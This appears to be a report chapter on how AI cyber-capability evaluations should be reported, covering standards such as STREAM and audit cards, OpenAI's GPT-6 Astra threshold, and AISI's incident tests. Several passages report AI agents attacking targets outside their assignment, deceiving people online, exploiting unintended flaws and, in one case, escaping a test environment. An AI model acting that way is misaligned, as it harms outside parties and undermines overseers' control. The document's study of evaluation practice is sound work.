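The US Department of Defense has had trouble recording even the basic facts of its wargames. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), identified ten quality frameworks in use across the department. The frameworks had 13 principles in common, so wargamers largely agreed on good practice, but they were much worse at sharing results. The department had created a central repository in 2015, but most organisations had no duty to contribute to it,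 and officials complained that it lacked consistent reporting standards. Several officials did not know it existed, and others thought nobody maintained it any more.

GAO recommended a department-wide approach to sharing this information, including "requirements or standards for reporting wargame data". The department agreed and paid for a study, but as of December 2025 it had given GAO no update, and the recommendation was still open. GAO has closed three of its ten recommendations, and those three concern the education and qualifications of wargamers. Even a full set of standards would mainly have helped officials learn from each other's games, because most games are classified.

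### STREAM's criteria for model reports

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed published AI red-teaming exercises and found a similar gap, with no unified protocol for reporting the results. It proposed that reports disclose at least four things: the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer fixed as a result, and any other evaluations of the system. The item about goals addresses the problem Van Riper found in the Millennium Challenge analysis plan, under which every permitted outcome counted as success.

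McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) followed with a much more detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies about the reports that developers publish with new models, often called model cards or system cards. They worried about both excessive and insufficient caution, since a vague report can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. For example, testing a model only with its safeguards on may make it look less dangerous than it would be if users got around them.

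STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance.** The developer explains which capability and which threat the test concerns, says what result would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and prints a sample question with a response.
- **Test construction, grading and scoring.** The report gives the number and type of questions and the scoring method. It also describes the graders, whether human or automated, and how far they agreed with each other.
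- **Model elicitation.** The developer names the exact version, lists the safeguards that were on and describes the techniques used to draw out the model's best performance.
- **Model performance.** Readers get a typical score and perhaps the highest, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under other test conditions.
- **Baseline performance.** The developer compares the model with people, describing who they were and how their test differed, or explains why it used another comparison.
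- **Results interpretation.** The developer states an overall conclusion and what evidence would overturn it, predicts near-future performance, and describes any notable disagreements. It also says how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so only about 23 apply to any one test. The time allowed for interpretation is an unusual thing to disclose, but it helps readers judge whether a result could have affected the decision to release a model, which is unlikely if staff finished the test the night before.

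Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks about chemical and biological misuse. It leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies, although an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues said they would update the standard over time and that extending it to cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward". They are right about much of it, because a model version or a number of runs means the same thing in any field. But the criteria are written for sets of questions whose answers someone can mark. A cyber range test may be a single task lasting many hours, in which the outcome depends on the layout of the network, the defenders, the model's starting position and whether an engineer restarts it. STREAM's checklist has no separate criteria for these, or for the time, tokens and money that each run used.

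STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a developer could earn full marks for a complete description of a trivially easy test. The description would still help readers, because it would show them that the test was easy. STREAM lets developers leave out dangerous details if an independent third party sees them and provides a statement for the report.

### What published reports leave out

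*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were marking against their own standard. But in most cases two of them marked each test independently, and they invited the companies to object. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so the marks show what they chose to disclose rather than whether they followed a rule.

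Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve a lot by copying each other. No company met any of the other seven for any test, which included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would overturn the company's conclusions. For any single test, Google DeepMind met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, and Anthropic at most 11 of 23.

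Readers can be misled when a report omits how a test's format might affect the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older model o1, which suggests that OpenAI had made no progress. In that version of the test, the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later required both models to choose every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result. It could not have compared its format with the one SecureBio recommended, because SecureBio published that format only after OpenAI's report.

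Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others. But the experts had taken a harder version of one test than the model had, so even the improved comparison needed a caveat. Similarly, readers can't compare a model's time on "The Last Ones" with AISI's estimate of how long a human would need unless they know what that human would start with.

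STREAM's criteria mostly concern the test itself, while *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people and arrangements around it. The paper reviews 25 earlier works on AI evaluation and presents a template with six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluate, how they do it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (how the auditors were chosen and who paid them), and how others review it. Developers or outside auditors can add these details to an existing report. For each feature, they should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

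Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports that developers and outside testers had published on leading AI systems from 2023 to early 2025. A report got 2 for covering an item comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the auditors evaluated (scope) | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
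| Review | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 0.15 |

The two lowest averages understate the gaps in disclosure. Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on access and resources, and none covered them comprehensively. Seventeen had nothing on integrity. In Downes-Martin's terms, the reports described the inner game but left out the outer game. Without these details, readers can't judge whether the testers had enough time and access to find a dangerous capability, or whether anyone had an interest in their not finding it.

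Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly the reports described the tests, so the scores don't show that the tests were biased or badly run. A report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. The sample is small and includes general technical papers as well as safety reports, so the averages may be different for attack-capability tests. Practice also varied within organisations. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across all nine items, which suggests that the company knew how to give this information but had no consistent rule for doing so.

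### What testers and government institutes recommend

In *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, CSET researchers Ji and Shea-Blymyer presented interviews with 17 AI red-teamers at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2026. They found that the form of an exercise depended largely on the organisation's circumstances and its threat model, meaning its picture of who might attack and how. The interviewees agreed that reports should cover the threat model, the methods, the harms testers elicited, and information that helps someone fix the problem.

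The last two items suit a safeguard test, in which a harmful answer is a fault the developer can correct, but they suit an attack-capability test less well. If a model takes over a simulated network, the finding is that it has the skill to do so, and the developer may be able to do little about that. Defenders of real networks may have the greatest need to act, and they need to know which defences the model faced. "Methods" could cover this, but only if testers agree on what the word includes.

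AI red-teamers vary widely even in how much they disclose about the instructions they give. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) collected 228 works on AI red-teaming, 190 of them about automated methods. Some researchers had published their full prompts, some had withheld them to prevent misuse, and others had mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. The review excluded cybersecurity exercises, but instructions matter there too. A model told to avoid detection may behave quite differently from one told only to reach a server, just as Red behaved differently at Millennium Challenge when controllers told it to switch on its radars.

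Government institutes have also agreed on some minimum disclosures. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI Safety Institute wrote for the AAIMES Network of such institutes, recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions the testers chose.

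The institute supports report templates but warns that rigid ones may encourage gaming or hold back better methods. Wargamers in the Department of Defense made a similar case to GAO for keeping several frameworks, because different games serve different purposes. This is a good argument against a uniform test but a weaker one against a uniform list of facts to report, since a tester who had no defenders on a range can write "none" in the space for defenders.

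### What the law requires in public

Developers also have legal duties to report on risk, but these require far less detail about tests than STREAM or audit cards do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply without stating the number of runs, the starting access (what the attacking system had at the start) or who decided that an attack had succeeded.

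New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A successful attack on a simulated network is a test result and not normally an incident, so the incident deadline would do little to get test details published.

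Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk, covering the model's evaluations. They publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive material. The AI Office may therefore learn much more about a test than the public does. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has released a template for a company safety framework, with sections on qualified evaluation teams, adequate resources and the contents of model reports. An earlier version of the template followed a draft of the code.

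All three sets of rules also cover models that a company uses internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that developers must report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. It gives the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff could use for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Tests from such a period may be defenders' most useful warning, but a report on remaining risk need not describe them in enough detail for defenders to use.

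### The US testing standards of August 2026

In the United States, by contrast, a June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for both this task and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to such models before release.

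On 3 August the White House said it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

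There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, because developers could train a model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, and attackers could learn from them. These reasons apply much less to the kind of network, the number of runs or the definition of success. According to a summary by IAPS, the order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some outsiders may get this information. But the public could learn that a model is "covered" without knowing what it had done to qualify. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

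### Wargame elements and AI criteria side by side

The table below sorts possible disclosures into rules, resources, access and adjudication. "Published" means STREAM, the audit cards or the AAIMES Network's recommendations already include the item. "Analogy" means the item comes from wargaming and has no separate entry in STREAM's checklist or among the audit card features. The case for the "analogy" items is that similar omissions misled people in wargames and could clearly do the same on a cyber range. This is a weaker case than the one for items that AI evaluators have discussed and agreed on.

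| Group | What to disclose | Related wargame element | Existing AI criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Purpose of the test, and what result would count against the claim | Objectives | STREAM: threat relevance and results interpretation | Published |
| Rules | Instructions to the model | Rules | STREAM: elicitation techniques | Published |
| Rules | Network layout, defenders and the cost of setting off alarms | Scenario, database and infrastructure | Audit cards: general description of the set-up | General item published, details by analogy |
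| Rules | Changes to the rules during the test | Rules and controllers | No separate item | Analogy |
| Resources | Number of runs and uncertainty | None, as many large wargames take place only once | STREAM: model performance | Published |
| Resources | Time, computing power and money | Scenario (time available) | Audit cards: access and resources | Published |
| Resources | Human help during a run | Controllers | No separate item | Analogy |
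| Access | Model version and active safeguards | Database (each side's capabilities) | STREAM: model elicitation | Published |
| Access | Starting access, such as passwords, source code or known flaws | Scenario (what players know and have) | No separate item | Analogy |
| Access | Evaluator access, meaning what the testers could see and use | Analysis (whether analysts saw the game first-hand) | Audit cards: access and resources | Published |
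| Adjudication | Scoring method, and who or what applied it | Models and controllers | STREAM: grading and scoring | Published |
| Adjudication | Rulings that changed or cancelled a result, with reasons | Analysis (undocumented hand waves) | No separate item | Analogy |
| Adjudication | Who chose and paid the testers, and their conflicts of interest | Culture and audience, and Downes-Martin's outer game | Audit cards: integrity; AAIMES Network: conflicts of interest | Published |

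## Reporting the rules of the test

A report's author can set out the rules of a test in eight entries, roughly in the order testers decide them. For each entry, the table gives a hypothetical claim, first without the disclosure and then with it.

| | What to write down | Claim without it | Claim with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question the test was built to answer | "The model took over the network." | "We tested whether the model could plan a long attack. It took over the network." |
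| 2 | The goal given to the model, quoted where safe | "The model chose to attack the network." | "We told the model to take over the network, and it did." |
| 3 | What was in and out of bounds | "The model found a shortcut to the main server." | "The model reached the main server through our scoring software, which we had forgotten to put out of bounds." |
| 4 | Whether anyone defended the target | "The model took over the network." | "The model took over a network with no defenders." |
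| 5 | Whether setting off an alarm cost anything | "Nothing stopped the model." | "The model set off 40 alarms, and none of them had any effect." |
| 6 | Whether the testers had planted a way in | "The model found a way into the network." | "The model found the way in that we had planted." |
| 7 | What result would count for or against the capability, fixed before the test | "The model is a capable attacker." | "Before the test, we set the threshold at three takeovers in ten runs. The model managed four." |
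| 8 | Every rule changed after the test began, with the reason | "The model succeeded in six of ten runs." | "The model failed four times. We then removed a firewall that had blocked every route, and it succeeded six times." |

### The question and the instructions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that one set of tests was meant to test what the model could do by itself. The experts who supervised it could step in for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. People normally direct this kind of work, so a skilled attacker working with the model might do better than these results show. A reader who didn't know the purpose of the tests could easily mistake the results for the most that a person and the model can achieve together.

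The author should quote the model's instructions (the prompt) because a paraphrase can leave out a line that changes how the model behaves. AISI published the exact prompt from a test it ran in July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had not done this for similar incidents. According to a reader's comment on the post, the prompt included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Anyone judging whether the model was unusually persistent would want to know that the testers had asked it to persist. If the full prompt would help attackers, the author can quote the lines about persistence, stealth and permitted targets, and paraphrase the rest.

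### What was out of bounds

Testers can tell a model to stay within a boundary or build a barrier that stops it from leaving. They should report which they did and what they told the model about anything they left unblocked.

One sentence in the prompt can greatly change a test's results. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an AISI experiment in which other AI models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra could reach, including the internet. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. When the instructions prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. Someone could accurately quote either figure as the rate at which GPT-6 Astra exceeds its assignment. The model often suspected that it was in a simulation,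 so neither rate may hold on a real network.

Bounds also affect what a success shows. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known flaw in the same software, and used that one to run its own code. OpenAI gave this as an example of why the score might be inflated. ExploitGym, by contrast, accepts a success only if an AI judge confirms that the model used the intended flaw. The ExploitBench success is weak evidence that the model can exploit an unfamiliar flaw, even though a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

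### Defenders, alarms and planted routes

A hardened system has its protections switched on and its known flaws fixed. A defended system also has people or software that notice an attack and respond to it. Reports should distinguish between the two, since a model might break a hardened browser in a laboratory but be caught using the same attack on a company.

The word "defended" is vague by itself, because it could mean antivirus software on default settings or a team that watches the network day and night. The author should say who or what defended the target, whether they could block the model or only record what it did, and whether they knew an attack was coming. Defenders who expect a test will probably watch more closely than usual.

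If alarms have no consequences in a test, a model may score well with skills that would not be enough on a real network. On Irregular's single-skill tasks, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100% for those that simulated network attacks but 52% for those about evading detection. The tasks were separate, so the rates can't be combined to estimate the chance of attacking a network unnoticed. But they suggest that the model would score lower on a range where the first alarm ended the run.

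Testers who have no defenders can still run detection software and report when the first alarm went off. They should also say whether they told the model that alarms mattered. If they didn't, the number of alarms may exaggerate how easy the model would be to catch, because it was given no reason to avoid setting them off.

When testers plant a weakness, they know the task has a solution, so a failure means the model missed something. A success shows that the model can find and use that kind of weakness, but not how often real networks have one. OpenAI planted nothing in its tests of a browser and an operating system, where GPT-6 Astra had to find unknown flaws in widely used software. Success there is much stronger evidence that the model can find flaws by itself, but a failure would have been harder to interpret because there might have been nothing to find.

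The author should also say whether the model used the planted route. If it found another route, the model may have been more resourceful than the testers expected, or the testers may have made a mistake in building the range.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

The analysis plan for Millennium Challenge did not specify any result that would count against the concept. Publishing a threshold in advance guards against this, and OpenAI had published one for GPT-6 Astra well before it had a result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, gives two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. One is to develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) at every level of severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with tools but no human help. The other is to "devise and execute end-to-end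 novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

Sixteen months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it. OpenAI released the model two days later.

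The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-supervised tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model had learned about the flaws it tests in training, so staff built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. GPT-6 Astra did far better on this version than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In the supervised tests, it found unknown flaws in a browser and in an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, and developed working attacks on both.

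Readers can check some of this. They can compare the definition OpenAI used in 2026 with the one from 2025, which is almost the same. Researchers with suitable access to the model can repeat ExploitBench, which is public. But OpenAI withheld the names and configurations of the products in the supervised tests because their makers might not have fixed the flaws yet. As a result, readers of the system card can't tell how well protected the browser and the kernel were.

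That is a serious gap, because the definition depends on the word "hardened". Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The two findings may be compatible, since Irregular may have used different products or a stricter meaning of the word. Its tests also had no public internet access, whereas OpenAI let the model use the web in its supervised tests. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says there is limited consensus on best practice in security. For comparison, it lists one of Meta's thresholds, which is more specific about the target and gives "fully patched" and protected by multi-factor authentication as examples.

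"Many" is also unclear. A browser and a kernel are two systems, and OpenAI did not say how many would be enough. It could have required working attacks on, for instance, three of five named types of software with all standard protections on. Such an exact threshold might go out of date quickly, or miss a dangerous model whose skills lay elsewhere, but readers could have checked it much more easily. The finding required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and contributed to delays, so the company probably did not use the vague wording to its advantage here, but another developer could use it to avoid such a finding.

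OpenAI was more precise about biology. It used an indicative threshold of 31% on a virology test, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and 54% on a test about laboratory protocols. GPT-6 Astra scored 56% on the first and 41% on the second, so readers can see that the first result pointed towards the capability and the second pointed away from it. The system card's text gives no comparable thresholds for the cyber benchmarks.

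The framework also committed OpenAI to halting further development if a model reached Critical, until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. In August the company paused only those activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, not all development. Whether this met the commitment depends on when OpenAI finished specifying the safeguards, so a report that a model reached Critical should give that date.

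### Changes after the test began

Testers can have good reasons for changing the rules, as the controllers of Millennium Challenge did when they refloated the fleet. The author should record what each change was, when and why the testers made it, and the results before and after.

OpenAI did most of this for the browser test. GPT-6 Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. A report needs both figures, because the final attack built on the first 29 hours of work, and that work targeted a weaker browser than the one people use.

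Benchmarks change between tests too. OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and prevents it from installing extra software during a run, partly to make cheating harder. A lower score on this version than on the old one could mean a model is less capable, or only that it had fewer tools and shortcuts.

If testers discover a mistake after publication, they should correct the report and record the correction. OpenAI's system card opens with a dated change log, where OpenAI explains in one entry that it revised some health scores because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

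### AISI's incident report of August 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (4 August 2026) describes a test in which AI agents (models that act through tools) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The test used seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI wrote that this was "not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment", and that the public could not buy these models in the configurations it had tested.

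*When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the company Chaos Labs' account of AISI's technical report, explains that people and systems outside the range were meant to be off limits. The prompt listed which networks were in and out of bounds, but it did not specify how the agents could use the internet, and it did not forbid them to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt put the intended way into the network out of bounds, so the agents had reason to think that the task was impossible within the rules.

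AISI counted both the runs and the separate actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The overall figure, 10 of 122 runs or about 8%, combines very different rates for Mythos 5, at about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 3%. None of these percentages is a good estimate of how often the models would do this elsewhere. AISI had designed the test to compare two ranges, and some of its prompts contained the mistake. Some agents also found material that earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

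The headlines gave a different impression. Moon (2026) was titled *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) had a more careful headline, but the line beneath it said that the models "went rogue". *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) ran in Scientific American under a headline saying that agents had gone "rogue" again, although its text explained that they had not broken out of AISI's test environment. The word "rogue" suggests that the agents had escaped, but AISI had opened the connection itself.

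Other writers reported the test conditions more faithfully. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* took the word "unsanctioned" from AISI and quoted its statement that this was not an escape. Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off, a description that held the institute responsible rather than the models.

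The timing made confusion more likely. In July, OpenAI's agents really had escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recounts. In a third case that month, Irregular's testers had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that people who conflate incidents with different causes will choose the wrong remedy. An escape calls for stronger barriers, but after AISI's test the more pressing questions were whether the agents needed open internet access at all and what the prompt should have told them about using it.

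Schneier read the prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that talk of "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind such an incident. But the rules don't explain everything, because some agents went beyond the intended task even when their instructions were correct and they could have solved it as planned. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the behaviour deserved serious attention because it had appeared in models from several developers. Publishing the prompt let people outside AISI argue about the actual instructions, though it did not settle this disagreement.

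### Whether realistic tests need loose rules

Some testers may object that detailed rules make a test unrealistic. Real attackers use the internet, trick people and ignore any list of permitted targets. A model limited to a narrow set of actions may look less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands. AISI gave a similar reason for allowing internet access and switching off the filters.

This is a good argument for loose rules in some tests, but it does not justify leaving them out of the report. Testers can allow exactly the same behaviour and publish the fact that they allowed it. They can't list every loophole in advance, but they can list what the prompt prohibited and what the set-up blocked, and readers can assume that everything else was open. For AISI's July test, a short statement could have read:

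> Seven models attacked two simulated networks. They had access to the open internet, and we disabled the developers' cyber filters where we could. We told the models which networks to attack but not what they were allowed to do online. In some runs, our instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route into the network.

AISI's report contained most of this information, but in several different sections. Journalists would have found four sentences at the top easier to work from, although some would still have used the word "rogue".

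Testers can also run a test with and without an explicit limit, as AISI did when it compared prompts that prohibited internet access with prompts that did not mention it. The version without the limit shows what the model may do when nobody has set one, and the version with the limit shows how well the model follows it. Simulating the internet protects people outside the test, but a model that notices the simulation may behave differently.

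Disclosure does not help the people whom an agent contacts during a loosely controlled test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and revised how it designs tests, and that it could now resume most of the paused tests. Anyone comparing scores from before and after these changes should mention them, because a model that can no longer freely download tools may score lower without being less capable.

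## Reporting time, money, human help and number of attempts

Two teams can test the same model on the same range under the same rules and publish different success rates because one team let each run last longer. The table lists eight things to report about the resources used to get a result. For each, it gives a made-up example, then what AISI included in its April 2026 post about Mythos Preview's attack on The Last Ones.

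| What to write down | Hypothetical entry | AISI's April post |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | "Up to 50 million tokens per run, counting everything the model read and wrote" | Up to 100 million per run |
| Elapsed time | "Median 6 hours, longest 11 hours" | Not in the post |
| Cost per run | "$70 on average, at list prices in March" | Not in the post |
| Scaffold and tools | "A simple agent program with a command line and Python" | Not in the post |
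| Effort spent on prompts | "Two engineers spent three days improving the prompt on a different range" | Not in the post |
| Human help | "An engineer restarted a frozen program in runs 4 and 9" | Called the attacks autonomous |
| Number of runs | "12" | 10 |
| Kind of figure | "Average over all runs, with the best run shown separately" | Average steps, range across runs and number of full takeovers |

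A report that gives a token budget should say which tokens it counts. An AI agent usually rereads its earlier work at every step, so counting only the text it writes gives a much smaller number than also counting what it reads. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted everything the tested model read and wrote, including its reasoning. A report should also describe the scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent, because it affects how much of the budget the model can use. Some models in that study could hold only 200,000 tokens at once, so when a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written. Without something like this, a model would have trouble using a budget of 100 million tokens.

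One run can also contain many attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting raised scores by 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. A report should therefore give the number of answers allowed and the feedback the model received. In the cyber tests they analysed, the models received confirmation when they had completed the task. This is fairly realistic, because someone who takes over a server can usually tell.

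Reports should list elapsed time separately from token use, because defenders can respond while an attack is under way, even if it uses few tokens. Testers should also separate the time and money spent developing a prompt from what each run requires, because an attacker who copies a working prompt doesn't have to repeat the weeks of work someone else spent finding it.

### The Last Ones, from three in ten to six in ten

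In the April test, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI was right to publish both the average and the number of takeovers, because ten runs that all stopped at step 22 would have given the same average with no takeovers. The steps also vary in difficulty, so a model that reaches step 22 has not necessarily done two-thirds of the work.

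The curves in the chart are based on different numbers of runs. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that. If an older model's average jumps at 10 million, the cause may be the change in the number of runs. AISI marked this point with a dashed line and explained it in the caption, so anyone who copies the chart should include the caption.

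Mythos Preview was still getting further as its runs approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve with more. The April result is therefore a lower bound on what that version could do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, which AISI tested later, completed the range in 6 of 10 runs. More tokens might have added little for the newer version. McFadyen and colleagues found that its average progress had levelled off before 100 million tokens, at a high number of steps but short of all 32. They called a curve level if the gain from the last doubling of the budget implied that a tenfold increase would add less than one percentage point.

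The Last Ones is no longer AISI's hardest test. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, one of a series of harder ranges it had built since April.

### What ten runs can show

An attacker who fails can often try again. If a model succeeds in a proportion p of its runs, and the runs are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and ten runs, this is about 97%. On average, an attacker needs 1/p runs for each success.

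| Success rate per run | At least one success in 5 runs | In 10 runs | In 50 runs | Average runs per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% | 50 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% | 10 |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% | 3.3 |
| 60% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.7 |

A claim that a model solved a task "at least once" means little without the number of runs. A model with a 10% success rate has a 41% chance of solving the task at least once in five runs. To rule out lucky successes, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeded in at least two runs. A model with a 10% success rate would have an 8% chance of meeting that stricter standard in five runs.

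The formula applies to repeated attempts at one task, and its results can be badly wrong if someone puts in an average over many tasks. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of puzzles. It might have a 5% chance at each puzzle, in which case repeated attempts would eventually solve them all. Or it might always solve one puzzle in twenty and never solve the others, in which case repeated attempts would not help. Testers can prevent this confusion by publishing the success rate for each task.

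The runs must also be independent, so testers should say whether they restored the network to its original state after each one. Without a reset, a later run may begin with a password or an open connection left by an earlier one.

Ten runs also leave a lot of uncertainty about p. The exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%. The 97% chance above is therefore uncertain too. If p were 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would be only about 50%.

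For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first interval. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, a split of their nine successes at least this uneven would have occurred by chance about 37% of the time. Stronger evidence that the newer version had improved includes its success on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never completed. Small counts can also change between reports. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post reported 3 of 10. Neither figure should change anyone's view of the model much.

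The expected cost per success is the average cost per run divided by the success rate. AISI gave no cost for Mythos Preview in April, but it can be roughly estimated. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cost of roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. That suggests about $425 per run, or about $1,400 per takeover at a 30% success rate. The 95% interval for the success rate gives a range of about $650 to $6,400 per takeover. Successful runs may stop early and cost less, so a tester with the actual bills could give a much more accurate figure.

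### Why more runs don't add more networks

The interval of 7% to 65% reflects only chance variation between runs on The Last Ones. It doesn't apply to the share of companies whose networks Mythos Preview could take over, because all ten runs attacked the same simulated company.

Suppose a model can always take over three in ten company networks and can never take over the rest. Ten runs on one network will produce ten successes or none. Neither result is close to the 30% success rate across networks that a government planning its defences would want to know, and another hundred runs on the same network wouldn't bring the estimate any closer.

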